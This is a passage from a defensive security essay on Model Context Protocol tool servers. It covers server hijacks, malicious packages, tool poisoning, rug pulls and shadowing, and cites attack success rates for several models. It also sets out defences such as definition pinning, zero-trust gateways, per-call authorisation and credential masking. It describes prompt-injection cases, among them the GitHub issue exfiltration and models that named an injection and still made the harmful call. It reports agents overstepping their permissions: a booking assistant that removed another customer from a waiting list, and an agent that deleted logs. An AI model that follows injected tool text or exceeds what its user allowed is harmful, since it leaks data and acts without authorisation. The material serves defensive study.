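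## Approved servers that are hijacked or change their tools

An approved address can still belong to the right publisher and yet lead to tools that the accounting firm never reviewed. Suppose `mcp.invoices.example` has the same owner, certificate and IP address as on the day of the review, but the tools behind it now behave differently. Any of four events could explain this:

- An intruder has taken control of the server.
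- The publisher has started stealing from its customers.
- The publisher has sold the product or handed it to someone else.
- The publisher has released an ordinary update, and a tool now does more than it did.

An address check gives the same result in all four cases, but the firm should respond differently to each. After a break-in, the firm can work with the publisher, who can shut the intruder out and replace stolen keys. If the publisher itself is stealing, the firm has to remove the server. If the server has a new owner, the firm needs to review it again, and after an honest update, someone needs to compare the new tool with the old one.

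### Intruders

In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a registry that also runs tool servers for their developers. The software building one developer's server could read an administrative key, although Smithery had assumed it could read only that developer's files. The key let GitGuardian's researchers run code on more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them tool servers. They recorded the traffic to one server and found an API key that a client had sent. An intruder with the same access could have altered many publishers' tools at once without changing any server's address.

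The researchers came across the flaw while studying Smithery's servers for another project. They reported it on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed key the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Two months later, thieves did exploit Salesloft, a company with access to many customers' data. Businesses connect its AI chat agent, Drift, to Salesforce and other services. Salesloft stored OAuth tokens for these connections, and anyone with a customer's token could read the records that the customer had opened to Drift. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

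*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that thieves used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The customers had approved Drift, and Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens from whoever held them.

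Checking the caller's address might have helped here. Most of the IP addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to exit points of Tor, an anonymity network. If a customer had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's own addresses, requests from those exit points would have failed. The rule wouldn't have stopped an intruder working from inside Salesloft's systems, but it is a sensible second check in case someone steals a token.

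One case involved an agent application instead of a tool server. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The Windows and macOS builds of two versions were affected. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel into it. An Anthropic employee said that the copies on the company's own channels were safe. Users who installed the tampered copy had gone to the correct marketplace and assumed that any extension listed there under Anthropic's name came from Anthropic.

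### Publishers who turn malicious

Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of its official tool server, added to it, and published it on the npm package registry as `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded the package as malicious on 26 September. Koi calls the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

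Nobody knows how many emails the developer took. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of installations is also uncertain.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. That looks more like an impersonation planned from the start than what Koi describes, a betrayal by a developer whose tool had been trustworthy for months. The developer never explained, however, and deleted the package from npm when Koi asked about it. Deleting it didn't protect people who had already installed it.

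Neither kind of allowlist would have helped much. A firm that approved a command running the newest version would have received version 1.0.16 automatically. The hidden copies went out through Postmark's own mail service, so an egress allowlist that let the tool send email would have let them through too.

Attackers used a similar method in 2026 with AI skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, they cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

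### Handovers

A company that buys the invoice service gets its domain, its code and its place on customers' allowlists. There seems to be no well-documented case of a tool server that began attacking its users after a sale. The nearest evidence is in *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name.

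Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations. But the registry records nothing that would distinguish a migration from a takeover, and it doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. A firm that approves exact URLs is better protected than one that approves names, because its allowlist would block the new host until somebody reviewed it. If the new owner keeps the old host, neither list shows any change.

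Other silent changes are common. In about 41% of the servers with several versions, a description was rewritten or an endpoint moved while every identifier stayed the same. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check when a particular tool changed.

### Honest updates

In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, one tool took two arguments, the command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a third, which specifies the shell that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a firm that had written rules about which commands were safe in one shell could no longer rely on them, because the agent could now choose a different shell.

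In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) looked for updates like this in 604 releases of 39 tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to tools' argument schemas between consecutive releases, 580 of them compatible with old calls. At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, a web-scraping tool gained an argument for an address to notify. These changes came from a handful of servers, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is across MCP.

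Agent applications rarely ask users to approve such changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including development kits, applications and a security scanner. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again after its schema widened. Visual Studio Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so an old approval covers the new version. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a similar flaw in Cursor, in which a user's approval of a harmless configuration file remained valid after an attacker changed the file's contents.

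### How a tool definition affects other tools

Changing the wording of a tool definition can be as dangerous as changing the tool's code, because the model uses definitions to decide which calls to make. Researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for putting instructions or misleading claims in a definition to influence the model. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs applied the term to hidden instructions, definitions that change after approval (a "rug pull"), and definitions that interfere with another server's tools ("shadowing").

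A poisoned tool can affect the model even if the model never calls it. Suppose the accounting firm also connects a currency converter. The model reads the tool definitions from all its servers together, so it sees the converter's description even when the bookkeeper asks only about invoices. If that description contains an instruction about handling invoices, the model may follow it while calling only the firm's trusted tools. The firm's log would then contain only ordinary-looking calls to approved addresses.

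The data can also leave through a trusted tool. If the firm has approved an email server, the converter's description could lead the model to email the ledger to a stranger. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration described by the NSA worked in much the same way. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) notes that *MCP-ITP*, a system for generating such attacks, makes the model misuse a powerful legitimate tool without calling the poisoned one.

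A tool's definition can also draw calls away from another server without an explicit instruction to do so. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two real servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and Exa. Exa's description praised the quality of its results and strongly encouraged the model to use its tool for any coding task. The model could then call Exa even when a user asked for Context7 by name. Exa may have intended this only as marketing, but an attacker could use the same technique to receive queries meant for another server.

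Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. If the converter advertises its own `find_invoices`, an application that carelessly merges the servers' tool lists may send the firm's query to the wrong server. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models tools from several servers and recorded 154 invalid calls, some caused by clashing names. A check that matched each call to a specific server and tool rejected all 154. An application can similarly store each approval under both the server's name and the tool's name, so that permission for the invoice company's `find_invoices` never covers the converter's.

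### Attack rates in 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest recent test of tool poisoning. The researchers connected each agent to a legitimate server, which had tools for reading files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one. The user's request was harmless, and the researchers planted a secret in the agent's files to see whether an attack had worked. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks (libraries for building agent applications), for 9,720 trials in July 2026.

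After excluding trials that failed for technical reasons or that a framework couldn't run, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate depended mostly on the model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Trials with a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
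| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The overall rate includes attacks that did different amounts of harm. In most successful attacks, the model made a call that would have helped the attacker, but the malicious server only recorded it or the call stayed on the local machine. In 742 trials, about 8% of those with a result, the attacker's test address received a web request. Only the legitimate server's tools could send one, so these trials are direct evidence that a malicious server can influence what a trusted one does. In 255 of them, just under 3% of all trials with a result, the request contained the secret.

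Models sometimes flagged an attack and carried it out anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it described the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. A warning in the model's answer therefore does not prove that the data stayed private.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing request. Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as secure, since the model still tried to make the call.

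These rates are probably more reliable as a comparison between models than as a forecast. A second full run gave almost the same overall rate, and 93.5% of individual trials gave the same result both times. But every model faced the same 45 scenarios, which were based on published techniques that the newer models may have seen in training. An attacker who tailors the wording to one model could succeed more often. The test also used single requests, not long conversations.

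Older results disagree about whether more capable models are safer. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that they were often easier to exploit in *MCPTox*, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. Shaikh and Montaruli found the opposite among Anthropic's models, where the newer ones resisted best, but Mistral's larger and newer models did worse than its smaller and older ones. Safety may depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

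*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents in a browser. Some attacks that relied on misleading descriptions succeeded less often against newer models. One attack's average success rate fell from 74% to 59%, and another's fell from 35% to 17%. An attack on the way pages register their tools succeeded every time against both older and newer models, so a better model may not fix a weakness in the protocol.

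Poisoned definitions may be rare, even though they often succeed. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 registered servers and found no overt tool poisoning. The scan could detect only obvious wording in public code, and a remote server can send definitions that appear in no public repository. Even so, the firm is much more likely to connect a carelessly built server than a poisoned one.

### Pinning the invoice tool

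A direct defence is to record the tool definition the firm approved and reject any other. This is called pinning, and it works for remote servers too, because every server has to send its definitions to the application. Pinning the invoice tool takes five steps.

**Serialise the definition.** The application writes the tool's name, description and argument schema as text in a fixed form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no extra spaces. Otherwise a server could set off a false alarm just by listing the same fields in a different order. The approved text might be:

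```
{"description":"Find invoices by supplier and payment status.","inputSchema":{"additionalProperties":false,"properties":{"status":{"enum":["paid","unpaid"],"type":"string"},"supplier":{"type":"string"}},"required":["supplier"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoices"}
```

The text can be hashed with a function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and no one knows a practical way to find a different text that gives the same number.

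The application stores the hash with the server's identity and the tool's name. It should also keep the hashed text so that a reviewer can later see what changed.

Whenever the application fetches the list of tools, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the earlier one before the model sees any definition. Checking only when it connects to the server would miss a change made during a session.

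**Ask again after a change.** If the hashes differ, the application hides the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text.

Suppose the publisher adds an optional argument, `send_to`, which makes the server email the results to any address. The bookkeeper's old queries would still work, so without pinning nobody would notice. With pinning, the new schema's hash doesn't match the stored one, so the application withholds the tool. The reviewer sees the added argument and can decide whether to let a model choose where the firm's invoices go. If the publisher also adds a `delete_invoice` tool, the application withholds that too because it has no stored hash for it. The firm's other tools keep working.

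The hash should cover everything the model reads or the application relies on, including a tool's title and the server's notes about the tool's behaviour. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks placed in those notes succeeded 24% of the time. The security scanner that Ameur and colleagues tested pinned only the description, so it did not warn when a schema changed. The firm also has to pin tools it doesn't expect to use, because the model reads their definitions anyway.

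Ameur and colleagues tested pinning against four staged attacks that each depended on a wider schema, and it blocked all four. It also suspended the tool in all six real updates they replayed, including the one to Desktop Commander. A script replaced the model in the staged attacks, which is reasonable because the application decides before the model can act.

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions. Some developers have resisted taking responsibility for changed definitions. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the rug-pull problem to the maintainers of an MCP software kit, the maintainers replied that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a malicious server won't announce its own attack, but an application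 that computes its own hashes doesn't need an announcement. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library was the wrong place for validation, and Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes tool servers as trusted.

### What pinning misses

Pinning preserves whatever the firm approved, including a malicious tool. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched malware on Windows before the agent made its first tool call, so the wording of their definitions made little difference.

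Automatic scanning can catch some poisoned tool definitions at approval. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, often because a description sensibly recommended a related tool. The attacks it missed used other languages, phrased the instruction as a policy, or didn't rely on the description.

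A human reviewer may not see all the text either. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines characters that are invisible on an approval screen but still reach the model. None of Shaikh and Montaruli's 209 trials with hidden characters succeeded, so this may be a minor risk with the models they tested. An application can reduce the risk further by displaying or rejecting these characters.

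Ye and colleagues' system replaces the publisher's description of a tool with one written from the tool's source code, then runs the tool to check the new description's claims. On 52 tools from 12 servers, agents completed slightly more tasks with the new descriptions than with the originals, and each description cost about one cent to generate. The method needs the source code, so the accounting firm could use it on a local server but not on the remote invoice service.

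A server can also change what it does without changing its definition. In the malicious `postmark-mcp` release, for example, the developer added only the line that copied the emails. An intruder who takes over the invoice server could leave the definition of `find_invoices` unchanged and send every query to a second machine. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, none of the rules, including pinning, caught a change in behaviour when the schema stayed the same.

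For a local server, the firm can also pin the code, but pinning a version number is not enough. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight studied a tool server that his company had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages that its code needs. The launcher kept the server at the chosen release but downloaded newer copies of those packages. Of 35 servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installation methods that could do the same. Downloaded packages can be dangerous, as in June 2026, when a worm spread through MCP-themed packages on a public code index.

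Corelight then froze five servers by recording a hash for every package, installing the packages once and turning off updates. The team started the servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the recorded hashes every time.

To verify what a remote server is running, the firm would need a signed statement from a trusted party, and few servers offer one.

### Too many approvals

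Pinning interrupts people for approval whenever a publisher edits a definition, even to fix a typo. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues collected, pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools. The official reference servers caused 109 of these, about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers caused the other 1,895, about eight per update. New tools would have needed another 907 approvals.

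Nobody has yet measured how carefully people review changed tool definitions. But in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the prompts accumulated. If reviewers of tool updates tire in the same way, an attacker could hide one harmful change among dozens of harmless ones. An attacker could also spread the change over several updates. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists this gradual drift as a form of rug pull.

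Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new schema allows something that the old one didn't. If an update removes an option or makes an argument compulsory, the tool keeps its approval. This rule would have required 645 approvals instead of 2,004, and it still caught every compatible change that widened a schema. But it doesn't cover changes to descriptions, which accounted for most of the 807 approvals that didn't involve a schema change. Since a new description can redirect the model, skipping those approvals removes the check that matters most for tool poisoning. A safer compromise is to apply the rule to schemas and have a scanner sort the changed descriptions, with a person reading at least the ones it flags.

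The firm can also have one administrator review each change for everyone. The bookkeepers then never see a prompt, and the administrator can learn what a normal update looks like.

With local servers, the firm can wait before installing an update. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for 11 hours, and the OSV record for `postmark-mcp` appeared nine days after the malicious release. A two-week delay would have avoided both, provided somebody else found the problem first. But waiting also delays security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

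The firm can't postpone an update to the remote invoice service, because the publisher changes it for every customer at once. The old version of `find_invoices` is then gone, so if the administrator refuses the new definition, the bookkeepers have to look up invoices some other way. This pressures the administrator to approve the change quickly.

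## Zero trust and permission for each call

If the accounting firm pins the definition of `find_invoices`, it knows that the definition hasn't changed since the review. But anyone who relies on an allowlist also assumes that a reviewed party's tool is safe for a particular call with particular data. That can be false even when the address is correct, the publisher is honest and the software hasn't changed.

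### Hostile text from an honest server

GitHub's official tool server lets an agent read and change the code repositories its user can access. It also returns issues, which are discussion threads where people report bugs. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a stranger could use one to obtain private data.

The user in the demonstration has one public and one private repository, and works on them through Claude Desktop. The attacker opens an issue on the public repository and writes instructions for the agent in it. When the agent reads the issue, the server correctly returns the attacker's text. The model follows the instructions, reads the private repository and publishes private information in the public one.

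The attack does not exploit a bug in the server. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent can read the private data because the server works through the user's own account. The NSA blames the breadth of that access, because the user lets the tools read and write across all repositories instead of approving particular repositories or operations.

No address check would have prevented the leak, because the agent read the issue, read the private files and published them through the same approved server. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

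The Invariant researchers called the problem architectural, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. A user who checked each action could stop the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that the server alone supplied the whole lethal trifecta: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three would stop the attack. For example, a user could give the agent a key to only the public repository.

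Invariant used its own scanner, which it had an interest in promoting, to find the problem. It demonstrated the attack but did not report an actual theft. But the attack needs only ordinary GitHub features, so patching the server's code wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

An agent can also misuse a legitimate service without any attacker being involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. It was using the right booking system for its task, but the user hadn't approved those actions.

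### BeyondCorp and the zero-trust argument

Zero trust is the security principle that systems should never grant access based on network location alone. It began as a criticism of office networks, where companies blocked outsiders with a firewall and trusted nearly everything inside it. An intruder who got past the firewall could move easily through the network.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes Google's project of the same name, which moved the company's internal applications onto the public internet and stopped giving its office network special privileges. Suppose an engineer opens Google's code-review application from a coffee shop. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a device Google manages, and the engineer logs in with a password and a second factor. On every request, an access control engine checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, that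 the laptop is in good standing, and that Google currently has enough trust in both. The engine can also apply different rules within one application, such as stricter requirements for changing a bug report than for reading it.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; US National Institute of Standards and Technology Special Publication 800-207) sets out the general version of zero trust. A policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks the connection. Everything past the enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone", which Rose and colleagues compare to an airport's boarding area, where staff treat everyone who has passed security as safe. They want this zone to be as small as possible. An allowlist with no further checks makes the zone as large as the whole tool server, including every tool, every argument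 and all the text the server returns.

The zero-trust argument has four premises, each of which corresponds to one or more of the seven tenets in the NIST publication:

1. A network location doesn't show who is using a machine or what condition it is in. The tenet on communication states that "Network location alone does not imply trust", and requires the same security for requests from inside and outside the organisation.
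2. An attacker may already be at a trusted location. Under the tenet on monitoring, no machine is inherently trusted, and the organisation considers a machine's condition when it evaluates a request.
3. People, machines and threats change after a check. The tenet on enforcement therefore requires an organisation to keep re-evaluating trust while access continues.
4. Permission for one thing is not permission for another. The tenet on sessions limits access to the least privilege a task needs, and access to one resource doesn't automatically extend to the next.

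Therefore an organisation should base each decision on current evidence about the requester and the resource, and location alone should never be enough.

The fourth premise applies most directly to the GitHub case, where permission to work on public issues came with permission to read private code. Rose and colleagues are a little less strict than Google about timing. They would grant access per session and accept an evaluation of the requester made "sometime recently". Google's practice of checking every request suits tool calls better, because one session can include both a harmless search and a deletion.

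### When the organisation is the one asking

The main objection to applying zero trust here is that it was designed for an organisation judging requests to its own resources. Google owned both the applications and the laptops, but the accounting firm is making the requests, and the machine it most needs to judge belongs to the invoice company.

BeyondCorp depends heavily on inspecting machines. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined more than 15 sources of data about Google's devices and took in about three million changes a day. Software assigned each device a trust tier based on dozens of facts, such as whether a laptop had encryption and the latest security patches. A laptop missing a critical patch might be allowed to reach only the services needed to repair it. The accounting firm can't collect any of these facts about the computer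 behind `mcp.invoices.example`.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their tenets are limited to work within an organisation or with partner organisations, and write that an organisation "cannot impose internal policies on external actors". They allow for some policies on outsiders with a special relationship, such as registered customers, but those outsiders are still the ones asking for access. The firm could write a patching requirement into its contract with the invoice company, but it would then be relying on the company's promise, whereas Google measured patching itself.

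The objection is correct about the remote server, but there is another request to consider. Before the firm asks the publisher for anything, the agent asks to use the firm's data, keys and accounts. The firm owns all of those. If it treats the agent as the requester and its own data as the resource, it can apply much of zero trust before a call leaves the building:

| NIST tenet | What the firm can do | What it can't do |
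|---|---|---|
| Treat all data and services as resources | Protect its ledger, mailbox and keys | Set rules inside the publisher's server |
| Secure all communication, whatever its location | Encrypt calls and verify the server's domain name | Learn from this who runs the machine |
| Grant access per session, with least privilege | Send only the data a call needs | Limit what the publisher does with it |
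| Decide by dynamic policy | Consider the agent, user, tool, arguments and data | Consider the server's patches or running code |
| Monitor the condition of machines | Monitor its own computers and local tool servers | Inspect the remote server |
| Authenticate and authorise before access | Check the agent and its user before every call | Take data back afterwards |
| Collect information to improve security | Log calls and results | See what happens between them |

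Least privilege is the easiest principle to maintain after the change, because the firm decides what to send. Monitoring is the hardest, though a signed statement about the server's software could provide some of the missing evidence.

Government guidance from 2026 applies zero trust to agents in roughly this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies refer readers to the NIST publication and recommend a central policy decision for each request. They want agents to prove their identity again before every privileged call and to receive short-lived credentials for high-impact work. They also still recommend an allowlist of approved tools. This is compatible with deciding on each request, because the allowlist can block unknown tools while the policy decisions cover calls to known ones.

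### How a gateway checks a call

Per-call authorisation means deciding whether to allow each tool call based on the caller, the tool, the arguments and the data, instead of deciding once per server. A gateway, which is a program between the agent application and its tool servers, usually makes this decision. Like an allowlist check, it runs outside the model, so injected text cannot alter it.

When the model calls `find_invoices`, the gateway receives the call before the invoice company does. It identifies the agent and the person the agent is working for, and looks up the rules for that tool on that server. Then it compares the arguments with the approved schema and any stricter rules the firm has added, and checks whether the firm permits this data to leave. Finally it forwards the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision. The NSA similarly advises checking each call's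 inputs against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use them.

Suppose the firm lets its bookkeepers look up invoices but not delete them, requires the supplier field to contain one name from its own supplier list, and has marked one supplier as confidential because of a planned takeover. An allowlist of addresses would let all five of these calls through:

| Call to `mcp.invoices.example` | Gateway's decision |
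|---|---|
| A bookkeeper's agent searches for a paper supplier's unpaid invoices | Allow |
| An agent makes the same search for an employee with no access to the accounts | Refuse because of the caller |
| A bookkeeper's agent calls `delete_invoice` | Refuse because of the tool |
| A bookkeeper's agent puts the whole ledger in the supplier field | Refuse because of the argument |
| A bookkeeper's agent searches for the confidential supplier | Refuse because of the data |

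The gateway needs to check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad access to company computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the employee's wouldn't.

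Some attacks are visible only across several calls. In the GitHub case, reading an issue, reading a private file and publishing text are each normal actions. To stop the attack, a gateway would have to record that the agent had read text from a stranger, then refuse access to private repositories for the rest of that session. This would also block some legitimate work, such as fixing a publicly reported bug using private notes.

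### Written rules and enforced rules

An easier method is to list the permitted tools in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow the list. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this method with a proxy that enforces the list.

Uppala collected 507 tool definitions based on real services such as Stripe and Slack, and gave each a category, such as payments or analytics. An agent had permission to use tools from only one category. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks designed to make a forbidden tool look like the best choice. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation directly, a quarter implied it, a quarter included a claim of special authority, and a quarter led up to it with a harmless request. For each task, the model saw 71 to 182 tools.

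Each of three models did every task under three conditions. In one, it saw permitted and forbidden tools with no guidance. In another, its instructions listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. These are the shares of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
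|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked especially well on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks, including one in which a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund. With the written list, the rate fell to 22%.

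The proxy's result of zero unauthorized tool calls follows from its design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on the list it receives. The proxy checks each call again before forwarding it, in case the model invents a tool name or copies one from injected text. It reads the agent's role from a signed token, so text claiming higher authority has no effect.

The proxy added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per request, and 4.4 milliseconds or less in 99% of requests. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. However, Uppala timed the step that fetches the list of tools, not the second check on each call, and ran everything on one machine. A gateway that inspects long arguments or queries a policy service on another machine would be slower.

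The percentages for the written list probably overstate how often a model would break it in normal use, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool. In a second experiment the models could decline, and each received 100 requests, different from the 200 adversarial tasks, that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of them, while Llama declined only 13% of the time and Qwen 35%. Haiku may have been reluctant to use tools at all, since it also completed fewer than a fifth of ordinary requests. Two of the three models are small and old, and all three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

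Even so, a firm has little reason to rely on the written list. Compliance varied ninefold between models, and a model update could change compliance without anyone editing the rules. A long list is also unwieldy. Uppala estimates that naming 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) to every request.

Hiding tools had mixed effects on permitted tasks. The proxy never refused a permitted call, but the shorter tool list changed which tools the models picked. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1% with tools hidden, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

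Uppala's proxy checks the agent's role and the tool on each call but not the arguments, so its authorisation is incomplete. If the false refund request had gone to an agent with permission for payments, the proxy would have forwarded it. Uppala also assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool definitions or stolen the key that signs the tokens.

### Docker's access policies

Docker sells a version of this control to organisations. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, an administrator writes rules in the Cedar policy language, and Docker's gateway applies them when a developer registers a tool server and again when an agent uses it. Once the policies are active for a user, the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. A rule that forbids something overrides any rule that permits it.

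For the accounting firm, the administrator could permit registration only if the server has both the name `invoices` and the approved URL. This prevents a bookkeeper from registering the currency converter under the approved name, which is a weakness of name entries in other products. A second rule could allow calls to tools marked read-only, and a third could require confirmation for all other calls. Each of those calls needs a new confirmation, which the gateway ties to the exact request it evaluated, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different call.

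These rules are finer than an address check, but they have several limits:

- The server supplies the read-only label. A dishonest or careless publisher can put it on a tool that deletes records. If a tool has no label, Docker assumes that it can make changes.
- The confirmation prompt shows the server and the administrator's reason for asking, but not the arguments. A bookkeeper could approve a payment without seeing the amount.
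- An agent application that runs without a person can answer the prompt itself. Docker therefore advises administrators to forbid any operation that must never happen.
- If the policies aren't active for a user, the gateway permits everything.

The read-only label also doesn't indicate whether a tool call could leak confidential data. `find_invoices` changes no records, so the label would be accurate, yet an agent could put the firm's salaries in its supplier field. The rules that Docker describes match a tool call by the server's registered name and the tool's labels, so a rule that allowed read-only calls would let the salaries through without a prompt.

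Docker's gateway may also show the model some tools that the gateway will refuse to run. Uppala's proxy hides such tools, which also keeps any poisoned descriptions of them away from the model.

If a broader rule permits a server, deleting one line does not remove it. The administrator has to block new registrations by URL and separately block use under every name that developers have already given the server.

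### Location as a restriction

Network location can still inform access decisions. Rose and colleagues include it among the facts a policy may consider, and Ward and Beyer note that Google's engine can enforce location rules where necessary. Osborn and colleagues give the example of restricting requests from address ranges known to be malicious. In each case, a request's location can count against it but isn't enough to get it approved.

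Credential masking uses location in this way. Suppose the firm's agent runs a script that downloads invoices and needs a secret key to log in. Normally the script can read the key, so a prompt injection could make it send the key to an attacker. Anthropic offers an alternative in Claude Code's sandbox:

1. Claude Code gives the script a placeholder instead of the real key, and creates a new placeholder for each session.
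2. The script puts the placeholder in its request, as it would the key.
3. The sandbox's proxy checks the destination.
4. If the destination is on the list for that key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

If an injected instruction makes the script send its key to `files.example`, the attacker receives at most a useless placeholder. The script can still log in to the invoice service, and the real key never appears in its output or logs.

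The proxy has to decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder, and the setting that allows this is experimental. If it is off, the invoice service receives the placeholder and refuses the login, but the key isn't exposed. If the administrator doesn't list any destinations for a key, the proxy releases it to every host on the sandbox's allowlist, so a firm should name the one or two hosts that need each key. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a repository's own settings files because a malicious project could otherwise use them to send a user's keys to its author.

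Masking can also fail when a key is only part of a file. The administrator writes a pattern to identify the key, and if the pattern matches nothing, the file stays readable by default. A stricter setting blocks the file instead. On a Mac, Claude Code normally blocks such files altogether, so programs that need them can't log in from the sandbox.

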